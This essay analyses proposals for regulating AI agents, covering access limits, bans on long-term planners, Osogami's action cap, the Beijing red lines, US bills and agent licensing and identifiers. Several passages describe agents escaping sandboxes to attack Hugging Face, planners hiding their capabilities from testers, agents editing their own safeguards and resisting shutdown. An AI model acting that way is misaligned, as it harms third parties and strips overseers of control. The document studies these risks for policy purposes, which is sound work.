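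OpenAI's July 2026 test illustrates the danger of giving agents an opportunity to misbehave. It revealed much about what a large group of agents could do, but only because the agents escaped and harmed another company.

### Limiting access instead

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that keeping AI under control requires banning any kind of agent. They accept that AI capability will probably increase indefinitely, but they argue that this leads to a loss of control only if it first gives AI systems power, meaning the ability to change their surroundings. They would stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, whereas many others put their hopes in alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that match human interests.

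They take many of their methods from computer security and engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires. For example, the Lisbon agent could have a payment card with a £600 limit and permission to read the calendar but not change it. A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Designers can also make actions reversible wherever possible, or use a simple, reliable AI system to watch a more capable one.

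This is a strong objection to Mitchell and colleagues because some of their own examples are about access. They worry that an agent connected to a user's bank account could drain it, but the agent could not do that if it had only a prepaid card, however autonomous it was. Developers could prevent many everyday harms by limiting access, without anyone having to decide how much autonomy is too much.

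Mitchell and colleagues would answer that an agent that writes its own code may get around the limits, and something like this has now happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody gives a system access to consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. But OpenAI never decided to give its agents access to Hugging Face. The agents gained access even though OpenAI had put them in sandboxes, which are a form of access control. Better sandboxes might have stopped them, so the failure does not refute the approach.

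Narayanan and Kapoor also expect market forces to keep people from giving AI too much control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. The evidence so far is mixed, since Staufer and colleagues' index includes products that leave users little to do but watch.

Access limits are less likely to work against the planners that worry Cohen and colleagues. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI progress, discusses such controls in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group values them while AI is close to human level because they allow time to find something better. It concedes that they might work indefinitely if AI never gets much more capable, but sees no reason to expect progress to stop there.

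To explain the difference, Bengio and colleagues compare ordinary computer security with defense against a foreign intelligence service. A good password stops most criminals but not a government agency determined to get in, so intelligence services also try to make sure that their own people are not working for the enemy. The equivalent for AI is to make sure that a system's goals are safe, and the group says that nobody yet knows how to do that.

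Bengio and colleagues treat access limits as compatible with their own approach. The ways they list to make an agent less dangerous include reducing what it can do, narrowing its knowledge and limiting how far ahead it can plan.

### Acting before the risk is clear

Even if nobody can show that an agent is safe, it does not follow that the law should forbid it. Bengio and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle to justify a prohibition. They argue that when a catastrophe would be extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown, people should evaluate the risk carefully before taking it. They note that scientists have applied the principle to research that makes viruses more dangerous and to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

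Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements effectively ruled that out.

The asteroid comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because astronomers could measure the asteroid's path without moving it closer. If Cohen and colleagues are right about tests, the most direct way to measure the risk from a highly capable planner is to build one. Theory and experiments on weaker systems can reduce the uncertainty but not eliminate it.

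The two critics returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), which is mainly about people who misuse AI. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they require strong justification for what they call extraordinary measures. They consider a measure more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, falls on people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government.

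A ban on long-term planning agents clearly does the first of these. It probably does not do the second, because a company is more responsible for harm its agent causes by itself than for harm a criminal causes by misusing its product. A ban that a legislature passed in the ordinary way would not do the third. Their criticism therefore applies less to such a ban than to the emergency restrictions on AI companies that they mostly have in mind.

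A ban would forgo fewer benefits if AI could be useful without being an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and estimate how likely its explanations are, without pursuing goals of its own. It could help researchers design experiments, and it could check the actions an agent proposes and block any with too high a risk of harm.

The Scientist AI is a research plan, not a working system. To keep it from turning into an agent, Bengio and colleagues would, among other things, train it on a fixed objective with no influence from the real world. That might stop it from developing goals, but somebody could still turn it into an agent by running it in a loop, asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer each time. Bengio and colleagues also don't assume that society will refrain from building highly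 capable agents. They would use the Scientist AI as a guardrail on any that are built.

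## What a prohibition would forbid

A prohibition has to specify what it forbids, how officials would recognise it and what should happen to people who break the rule. Five proposals answer these questions differently. Cohen and colleagues would stop developers from building highly capable planners, and Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take unaided. A group of scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 would rule out systems that copy or improve themselves. In the United States in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Representative Ro Khanna announced plans to introduce a Human Control Over AI Act.

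| Proposal | What it would forbid | What triggers the ban | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Building a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent | The resources used in training | No fixed penalty |
| Osogami | Running an agent past its limit of unaided actions | The number of actions | Unspecified penalties for developers and deployers |
| Beijing statement | Systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval | The ability to do so | None, as it has no legal force |
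| Khanna | Models that improve themselves, or change their own core goals, containment or shutdown controls | The behaviour, until a federal agency approves it | Criminal penalties for some employees |
| Sanders–Casar | Permanently, artificial superintelligence; temporarily, developing advanced AI | Capability for the permanent ban, 10²⁵ training operations for the pause | Up to 20 years in prison; forced closure of companies |

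Neither American proposal would ban all fully autonomous AI agents. An agent could run all day without anyone checking its work and comply with both, as long as it avoided the abilities and training thresholds in the table.

### Judging a planner by what went into it

Cohen and colleagues' main rule, as quoted by the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, is that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents). They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build them. But by their own argument, testing cannot show whether an agent is "sufficiently capable", because a capable enough agent might hide what it can do.

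To get around this, they would judge a system by its training resources instead. In a passage that Osogami quotes, they would treat it as dangerously capable if its developers trained it with enough resources for it to "potentially exhibit" dangerous capabilities. The word "potentially" makes the rule strict, because a developer could not escape it by showing that an agent had deceived nobody in tests.

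A regulator applying the rule would first decide which abilities are dangerous, such as misleading the agent's supervisors. It would then estimate the smallest amount of training that might produce them, and forbid any long-term planning agent trained with at least that much. Training is usually measured in compute, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Osogami points out that compute is the only specific measure Cohen and colleagues suggest, and that they do not give a threshold.

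A hypothetical example shows why the limit is hard to choose. Suppose the regulator's best guess is that a planner might learn to mislead its testers after 10²⁷ training operations, so to be careful it sets the limit ten times lower, at 10²⁶. If better training methods then cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, after two years a planner could become dangerous with about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and after three years with about 3.7 × 10²⁵, which is within the limit. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, which would catch more and more harmless systems.

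The rule also applies only to planners, so a developer could lawfully use the same compute to train a language model that just predicts text. A short second round of training might then turn that model into a planner. If the regulator counted only the second round, the planner would appear to have used little compute, so the count has to include the compute used to train the original model. Controls on resources would also have to cover powerful models, not just computer chips.

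The advantage of judging by resources is that a company can tell before building an agent whether it would break the law, because it already knows how much compute it intends to use. The other four proposals mostly depend on what a system turns out to do or be able to do.

### A limit on unaided actions

Osogami agrees that nobody should build long-term planning agents, but he thinks training compute is a poor way to recognise dangerous ones. Training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well because they share a design and differ mainly in size and data, but agents get much of their reasoning ability from computation they do while running, for example by trying many possible plans and keeping the best. He also considers thresholds such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations arbitrary.

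A regulator could limit the computation an agent does while running, known as inference compute. Osogami rejects this for four reasons:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task and the model.
- Several people can run the same agent on one problem at the same time. Search involves chance, so more copies make it likelier that one finds a solution, and also likelier that one finds a catastrophic loophole.
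- An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it is unclear where a run begins and ends.
- An agent that keeps learning can turn a long search into a habit. Once it has found a good series of steps, further training can teach the model to produce the whole series with very little computation.

So he counts actions instead. He calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries a low risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe, and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. If T is the number of actions in a sequence, the rule in its simplest form is:

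*Sequences of T actions are acceptable once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever the state of the world at the start.*

Agents may take up to T actions in a row before a person has to step in. Designers must first remove any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon, so the rule covers only dangerous combinations of actions.

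Other safety methods judge an action by the situation in which the agent takes it. Osogami thinks this is impractical for global catastrophes, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or knows which features to watch. An agent's actions are much easier to record.

His paper has no worked example for actions, but suppose a company's agent handles refund requests and may take 20 actions in a row. The regulator will treat 20-action runs as strongly acceptable when it is 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 causes serious harm. Reaching that confidence takes about 30,000 runs if none causes any harm, and this agent completes that many in a week. After each week without harm, the company may raise the limit by one action. The limit reaches 100 actions after 80 weeks and 1,000 after 980 weeks, or almost 19 years.

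If the regulator doubled the agent's limit after each clean week, the limit would pass 1,000 actions in six weeks. Osogami's general principle would allow either pace, since it requires only that a new sequence be similar enough to sequences already known to be safe. His numerical example, which is about compute, accepts models trained with 10²⁵ operations if models trained with 10²⁴ have proved very safe. The same tenfold step for actions would raise an agent's limit from 20 to 200 at once. The size of the step determines whether the cap is close to a permanent ban or a delay of a few weeks.

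### Do slightly longer sequences stay safe?

The rule assumes that risk rises gradually with length. Often it will, but some harms need a minimum number of steps. If the refund agent needs 21 actions to steal from a customer, a million runs of 20 actions without a theft are no evidence that it won't steal when allowed 21. Osogami concedes that length is not a direct measure of risk. Longer sequences allow a wider range of outcomes, which is a good reason to have a cap but doesn't show that the next increase in the cap is safe.

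The word "all" also makes the rule very demanding. An agent that chooses between ten actions at every turn has 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 actions, and the company has seen 30,000 a week. Its evidence is about the sequences that one model tends to choose. A better model with the same tools might choose one that nobody has seen. Osogami wants the limit to apply regardless of how developers built the agent, yet he also warns that an agent may behave harmlessly until a preset date. A cautious regulator would have to collect new evidence for every new model.

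The refund example also understates how much testing could be needed, because one harmful run in 10,000 might be tolerable for refunds but not for human extinction. To be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a billion per run, the company would need about three billion runs without harm for each extra action.

The rule also cannot easily ignore the state of the world. Suppose an agent deletes a company's backups on Monday to save space, which does no immediate harm because the originals still exist. On Tuesday another run deletes the originals, assuming backups exist. Both runs are short, and either would normally be fairly harmless. Osogami defends leaving out the starting state by pointing to mathematical systems in which its influence fades over time, much as the original order of a pack of cards stops mattering after enough shuffling. He admits that the real world rarely works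 this way.

In this example, one of his objections to inference compute also applies to his own measure, since it can be just as unclear where a sequence of actions ends. His graph of joint actions would help only if someone noticed that Monday's run and Tuesday's run belong together.

For enforcement, Osogami suggests that developers or deployers submit a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit on the number of actions in a sequence, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The limit would depend on the type of agent. The agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit, perhaps because it was trained to treat stopping as part of its goal. Having the scaffold count the actions would be safer, since the rule is meant for agents that might resist control.

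Despite these problems, a crude cap can be useful even when nobody understands what an agent is trying to do. The attack on Hugging Face took several days, and it would probably have ended sooner if OpenAI had enforced a modest limit on the whole group's actions from outside the sandboxes. The cap is more convincing as a way to limit damage than as a way to prove that ever longer sequences of actions are safe, and Osogami presents it as a baseline for further research.

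### The Beijing red line

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing listing "red lines" for AI. One is that no AI system should be able to copy itself, improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability without explicit human approval and assistance. The others concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks autonomously, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these. Two of the scientists behind the statement, Bengio and Stuart Russell, also co-wrote Cohen's *Science* article, published the following month.

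The statement has no legal force and sets no punishment. It is an attractive model for a law because almost everyone can understand it, and it does not depend on a compute threshold that better training methods would make obsolete. A law based on it would also allow most agents, including the Lisbon agent that books hotels.

The wording raises two difficulties. First, the line concerns what a system is *able* to do. A model that could copy itself to another server would be over the line even if it never tried, so a regulator would have to test for the ability, whereas a rule against actual copying could rely on records of what happened. Second, it is unclear what counts as a copy. An agent that divides up a large job might start ten more sessions of the same model, so that eleven agents are at work even though the model's trained parameters stay where they are.

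The second difficulty is the exception for human approval and assistance. If a researcher tells an agent to improve the code that will train its successor, a person has approved the improvement, so the agent does not seem to cross the red line. The same would be true if the researcher approved a month of such work in one sentence and read none of it. How much the red line restricts AI research therefore depends on how specific the approval must be, which the statement does not define.

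### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Khanna, a California Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, gave CNBC a summary of his bill on 28 September 2026. Stan (2026) described the plan for The Next Web in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, but had not seen the bill, which Khanna had not yet introduced.

The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that, without a person's involvement, rewrite their main goals or alter the controls used to contain them or shut them down. The ban would last until the government had put safeguards in place and a new agency had approved the activity, so it is a moratorium rather than a permanent prohibition.

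Khanna himself defines self-improvement narrowly. "It's AI that can train itself," he told NBC, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, and he added that people cannot yet build it. By this account, the first half of the ban would not cover any current agent.

The boundary between humans training a model and AI training it can be unclear. By METR's estimate, Anthropic already relies heavily on its own AI in research, but people at the company still direct the work. If agents came to write all the training code and design all the experiments while one employee started each training run, humans would still formally be training the model. Unless the bill specifies how much of the work people must do, a company could comply by keeping that employee.

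The second half could matter sooner. A coding agent that can edit files may be able to edit its own settings, including the one that makes it ask for confirmation before running a command. That might count as changing its own containment. OpenAI's agents got round the barriers meant to isolate them, but it is arguable whether breaking out of a sandbox amounts to changing its controls. The ban's reach also depends on whether it covers every model that could change its containment or only those that have done so. The broader reading might cover many coding agents already on sale, while the narrower one would apply to a model only after the failure the ban is meant to prevent.

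The criminal penalties apply to people. According to CNBC, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, they cover developers who "disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems" or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Neither account gives a prison term. Stan adds that deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would become a crime against humanity.

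These offences do not quite match the ban. An employee who disables a model's kill switch commits a crime, but if the model disables it, prosecutors would have to prove that somebody knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. That could be difficult if the model was only being tested internally, as OpenAI's agents were in July.

### The Sanders–Casar ban and pause

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Rep. Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. On 3 September, Sanders's office had announced the bill as forthcoming in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, although MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported it as already introduced. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the Senate bill went to the Committee on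 Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House bill to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Neither has become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, and the sponsors narrowed their description of it during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their release introducing the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance "across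 most domains".

Current models already match people on a broad range of tasks, such as summarising documents and writing short programs, so a court might have found that the earlier wording applied to products on sale. Exceeding people across most domains is a much higher standard, and OpenAI's agents do not appear to meet it, judging by their record on the company's own research tasks.

A system also counts as superintelligence if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A narrower system might qualify if it were extremely good at cyberattacks or at developing biological weapons. Nobody can safely test whether a system could do these things, the same difficulty that led Cohen and colleagues to judge planners by the resources used to build them. A developer might discover that a model was superintelligent only after training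 it, when the developer would already have broken the law.

The pause would temporarily affect far more systems. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was not already on the market. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often to suit it to a particular job.

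The threshold is no longer especially high. The EU's AI Act uses the same number to presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, but it responds by imposing duties such as technical documentation. Osogami estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train. As The Standard describes the pause, a university laboratory that fine-tuned a downloaded copy would break the law. So might a company that retrained a released model to fix a security flaw, unless the bill makes an exception for repairs.

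Agents already on the market could keep operating during the pause. It is less clear whether their developers could improve them by adding memory or tools, since these additions don't change the model itself. Developers could still make them if the ban on modifying an advanced system covers only the trained model. If it also covers everything around the model, a developer might be unable to connect an existing agent to a new calendar.

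The bill also targets dangerous capabilities in systems that are not superintelligent. Casar said that it would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". According to the sponsors' release, the new department would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. MeriTalk, however, reports that the bill would prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities outright. Developers could keep a model if they only had to remove an ability from it. But hacking and writing good code draw on much the same knowledge, and nobody has shown that developers can reliably remove a skill such as hacking from a model that codes well.

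Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill would ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, and that certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could face fines and up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors compare these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. A company could lose the assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. It could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as a legal action that dissolves a company and cancels its charter.

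The recklessness standard is important because prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive meant to build a superintelligence, which would be very hard to prove if it were an unexpected result of training. They would have to prove that the executive consciously ignored a substantial and unjustified risk, which is how American criminal law defines recklessness. Internal safety reports would be the obvious evidence, and that could discourage companies from writing them.

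### Which agents each ban would catch

The proposals overlap little when applied to the same agents. The table applies each rule as if it were in force, and its entries for the American proposals are based on the sponsors' summaries and press reports.

| Agent | Cohen and colleagues | Osogami | Beijing self-copying line | Khanna | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon travel agent, using a model already on sale | No | Only past its limit | No | No | No, but the pause could stop developers retraining its model |
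| OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack | Only if they count as long-term planners | Yes, past the limit | No, though the statement's line on cyberattacks may apply | Perhaps, for escaping containment | Yes, probably through the pause |
| An agent that trains its own successor without people | Only if it plans well enough | Yes, past the limit | Yes | Yes | Yes, on Casar's account |
| A planner far better than people that asks permission for every action | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, if it exceeds people in most domains |
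| An agent on a small model that never asks permission and has no off-switch | No | Yes, past the limit | No | No | No |

The "probably" for OpenAI's agents is there because one of the models was unreleased. The pause would have forbidden deploying it if its training had passed 10²⁵ operations, which is likely for a leading company's newest model. A lawyer could argue that an internal test is not deployment, but training the model would have been illegal too.

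The fourth row shows the difference between concern about capability and concern about autonomy. Osogami's count stays low because a person approves everything this planner does. Cohen and colleagues would still forbid the planner because they expect it to be able to deceive the person who approves its actions.

The agent in the last row is closest to what Mitchell and colleagues oppose, because nobody can effectively control it once it starts. Only Osogami's cap would restrict it, and only by interrupting it at intervals. Khanna's ban would not apply unless the agent changed its own goals or controls, and a system built without an off-switch has no shutdown control to change.

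## Licences, registers and certificates for agents

Some proposals would let agents run once somebody has approved, listed or labelled them, rather than prohibiting them outright. These proposals rely on four instruments, which differ most clearly in whether an agent may run without them.

| Instrument | What it is | May the agent run without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Official permission to build or deploy an agent or model, which the authorities can withdraw | No |
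| Registration | An entry in an official list | Yes, unless the law makes the entry a condition |
| Certification | An independent body's finding that an agent meets a stated standard | Yes, unless a law, an insurer or a customer insists on it |
| Agent identifier | A label that tells others which agent they are dealing with and who is responsible for it | Yes, though others may refuse to deal with an unlabelled agent |

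A scheme that is officially a register can work much like a licence. If a law made every bank and large shop turn away unlisted agents, those agents could still run, but they could do very little.

One example can illustrate all the proposals. An online lamp shop with eight employees uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order and pays refunds of up to $100 by itself, but sends larger ones to an employee. The shop wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the payment account, but rents the underlying model from a large AI company.

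### Model, agent, company or use

If a regulator licenses the model, the AI company applies once, and the approval covers thousands of businesses that rent it, including the lamp shop. But the regulator learns nothing about the shop's payment account or the $100 limit, which matter most if the agent goes wrong.

To license an agent, a regulator would review its model, instructions and tools together. A shop using the agent would have to apply, and the approval would cover only that set-up. A licence for the company would remain valid when its agents changed, but would reveal little about what any one agent does. A regulator could also license a use, such as paying out more than $1,000 without a person's decision. Harmless uses would then need no licence, but a general-purpose agent can move from one use to another in an afternoon, for example if the shop lets it run the payroll as well.

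Feng and colleagues propose certifying an agent in a particular setting. Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues propose labelling each running copy of an agent. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposes registering the company that offers the agent. Khanna's planned bill would license models, and the Sanders–Casar bill would put them through a federal review.

### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues rate agents on a five-level scale according to the role the user plays. They propose a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer applies to an outside body, which could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a private company. The developer submits a working copy of the agent for private testing and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at the claimed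 level and no higher.

The outside body then runs its own tests. If the agent passes, the developer receives a certificate that other developers and agents can read. If it fails, the body explains why and asks for a better agent or a better case. Feng and colleagues do not propose a law making the certificate compulsory, so a developer could keep running the agent in the meantime.

The lamp shop would claim level 4, at which the user approves consequential actions. It might submit the results of several thousand test emails, along with the scaffold's code to show that payments above $100 wait for an employee's approval. A good tester would look for ways around the limit, such as a customer asking for three $90 refunds on the same $270 lamp. If the agent paid all three, it would have refunded $270 without approval, and the shop would have to fix the limit before applying again.

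The certificate describes how much a person is involved, not how safe the agent is. Feng and colleagues mainly want certificates to show testers where to focus. Testers could examine the planning of level 4 and 5 agents more strictly, and concentrate on the parts of level 2 and 3 agents that decide when to ask for help. Certificates could also help developers who combine agents from several companies. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might be very hard to steer or audit.

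### Identifiers

A certificate is of little use to people who cannot tell which agent they are dealing with. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier linked to information that anyone dealing with the system can look up. This information could include safety certificates or a contact who can shut down a malfunctioning system. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier refers to a particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about others of the same type. They think identifiers are most warranted where a system could have large effects, for example by making payments or contacting people.

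If a lamp shop uses an AI agent, the company that hosts the agent could issue its identifier. The shop would not have to apply to a regulator, and no regulator could refuse it. The pressure to have an identifier would come from others, such as a bank, which might decline payment requests from agents without one. If the agent began sending refunds to the wrong people, the bank could use the identifier to look up whom to call.

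Identifiers are much more useful for tracing honest mistakes than for stopping criminals, who can leave the label off or copy somebody else's. Copying is harder if each label carries a digital signature that the recipient can check. Warner's bill would take a step in this direction by asking the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or write standards for agents. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), these would cover ways to check that an agent is registered, and credentials that limit what it may do and that a user can revoke in real time.

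### The AI AGENT Act

Warner released his bill as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. He introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the U.S. Senate's record, he is the only sponsor and the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there.

The June draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) applies to "custodial user agents", meaning software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The authorisation must be limited in scope, and the user must be able to revoke it. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

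The company that provides the agent must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, before the agent uses a platform's interface. The FTC may accept self-attestation, in which the company vouches for itself. The FTC or a certifying body must evaluate the registration within 180 days, but the draft does not require the agent to wait for the evaluation, so until then it might operate on its provider's word. Senator Warner's office (2026) promises a system "swift enough to approve innovative user services", but the draft contains no approval step. It also attaches no consequence to a poor evaluation itself. The FTC's explicit remedy is to deregister a provider if the provider or its agent breaks its duties.

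The draft registers the provider, but the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Senator Warner's office describes the agents themselves as registered. It explains that this would keep out malicious apps posing as helpful ones, as Cambridge Analytica's did. Under the draft's wording, a company with forty agents could apparently register once, and all forty would lose their guaranteed access if the FTC deregistered it.

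The FTC may also recognise private certifying bodies, which must publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and check agents periodically. A certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, so anyone who accused the agent of breaking its duties would have to produce evidence to overcome it. The draft rules out a certifying body that earns most of its revenue from any single provider or platform. A body paid equally by ten competing providers would pass this test, although all its income would come from companies whose agents it checks.

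The duties resemble those of a lawyer or trustee. An agent must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or go against the user's reasonable expectations. It must protect the user's data and not use it for advertising. It must keep real-time records of its actions, show them to the user on request, and get the user's specific permission before handing its authority to another company's agent. No contract or consent form can waive these duties. When the FTC sets a fine, it must count each affected user as a separate violation.

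In return, registered agents would gain a right of access to large platforms, which would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. A platform that runs its own agent would have to give competitors functionally equivalent access. According to Biometric Update's *US senators draft legislation targets privacy safety of AI agents*, a platform could still turn away an agent whose provider is unregistered, that repeatedly facilitates fraud, or whose user has withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that fails its published security standards, but it would have to report the reason to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal to the FTC.

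The bill would regulate agents but also widen their use. Its official purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch services, and it sets no limit on autonomy. A level 5 agent could qualify if its user had authorised it, limited its scope and could revoke the permission. Anyone persuaded by Mitchell and colleagues might reasonably think the bill would give more unsupervised agents access to people's accounts, though with better records. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open how far compulsory access would give attackers more ways into a platform.

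Supporters reasonably reply that people will use agents anyway and that platforms will otherwise choose them. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) warns of "double agents", assistants that appear to work for the shopper but really work for the platform. Under the bill, an Amazon customer could use her own agent, and if she used Amazon's Alexa instead, Alexa would have to act in her interest.

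The lamp shop would not have to register if its agent handles refunds only on the shop's own website, which is too small to count as a large platform. The draft is less clear if the shop also sells through a huge online marketplace and its agent manages the account there. It counts a user who runs an agent for itself as a provider but does not define "user", so a court might have to decide whether a business counts as one.

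A customer's agent could also ask for a refund through that marketplace. It would need a registered provider and would owe duties to the customer but not to the shop. The shop's agent would owe the customer no duties. If the customer's agent mistakenly claimed that an intact lamp had arrived broken, the shop would lose money. The draft leaves this problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals on harm to businesses from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not allocate such losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers.

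An agent could still run without registration, and perhaps still reach the platforms. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill assumes that agents connect to platforms through a separate channel and does not address an agent that controls a user's browser and acts as the user. Warner cited the July attack involving OpenAI's agents when he introduced the bill, but the register would not have covered those agents because no customer had authorised them to deal with a platform. A companion bill, the Secure AI Development Act, comes closer to addressing such an attack because it would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment.

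### Licences for the most powerful models

Khanna's planned bill comes closest to requiring a true licence. Stan reports that a new federal agency would license both the training and the deployment of models. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would write the safety rules, audit the models and set standards for sealed test environments and kill switches. Independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory and report directly to the agency. Companies would also need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model.

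According to Stan's description of Khanna's summary, the agency's rules would determine what evidence an applicant must supply. The resident auditors would probably be an important source of evidence, because they could see tests that a company might leave out of its application. This arrangement would also have had a better chance than Warner's of catching the July attack early, because the auditors would cover unreleased models. Knowingly deploying a model after the agency refused it a licence would be a crime.

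The Sanders–Casar bill would first impose a pause on advanced systems for everyone, lasting until a new regulator had what Sanders and Casar call "clear rules and model review processes". If companies had to pass that review before releasing a model, it would in effect be a licence. The pause also depends on the regulator being fully staffed, so an administration that opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one that favoured AI could end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. The current administration is closer to the second, and The Standard notes that the administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

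The lamp shop would not have to apply for anything under either bill as long as it only used its supplier's model. But if Khanna's agency withdrew the supplier's licence, the refund agent might stop working, and the shop would have to find another model and test the agent again. The Sanders–Casar pause would also stop the shop from using its old refund emails to fine-tune a model above the bill's threshold.

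### Cost, change and volume

The most common complaint about licences is that they favour large firms, because an application may cost much the same whether an agent serves forty customers or forty million. Suppose certification costs $20,000 and a refund agent saves a lamp shop $15,000 a year. The shop will either give up its agent or rent one from a big company that can spread the cost over many customers.

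Legislators can exempt small firms. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Lieu–Moran bill applies only if training a system cost more than $100 million in computing and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. That would exempt the lamp shop and nearly every start-up, but the revenue test would also exempt systems not yet sold, such as the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack. Warner proposes cheap registration combined with a right of access, which could help a small agent company that a platform would otherwise shut out. The complaint seems strong against a licence for each agent and much weaker against a licence for the largest models, though Khanna's insurance requirement could make it harder for a new company to challenge the four companies he has in mind.

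Agents also change faster than officials can examine them. If the lamp shop edits its agent's instructions every week, it will have made about 25 changes by the end of a 180-day evaluation. Feng and colleagues' certificate applies to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so a change to any of these can invalidate it. They suggest quicker renewal for minor updates, but it is hard to tell which updates are minor. Adding the five words "be generous with loyal customers" to the instructions could double the shop's refunds. The AI company might also update the model when the shop has changed nothing.

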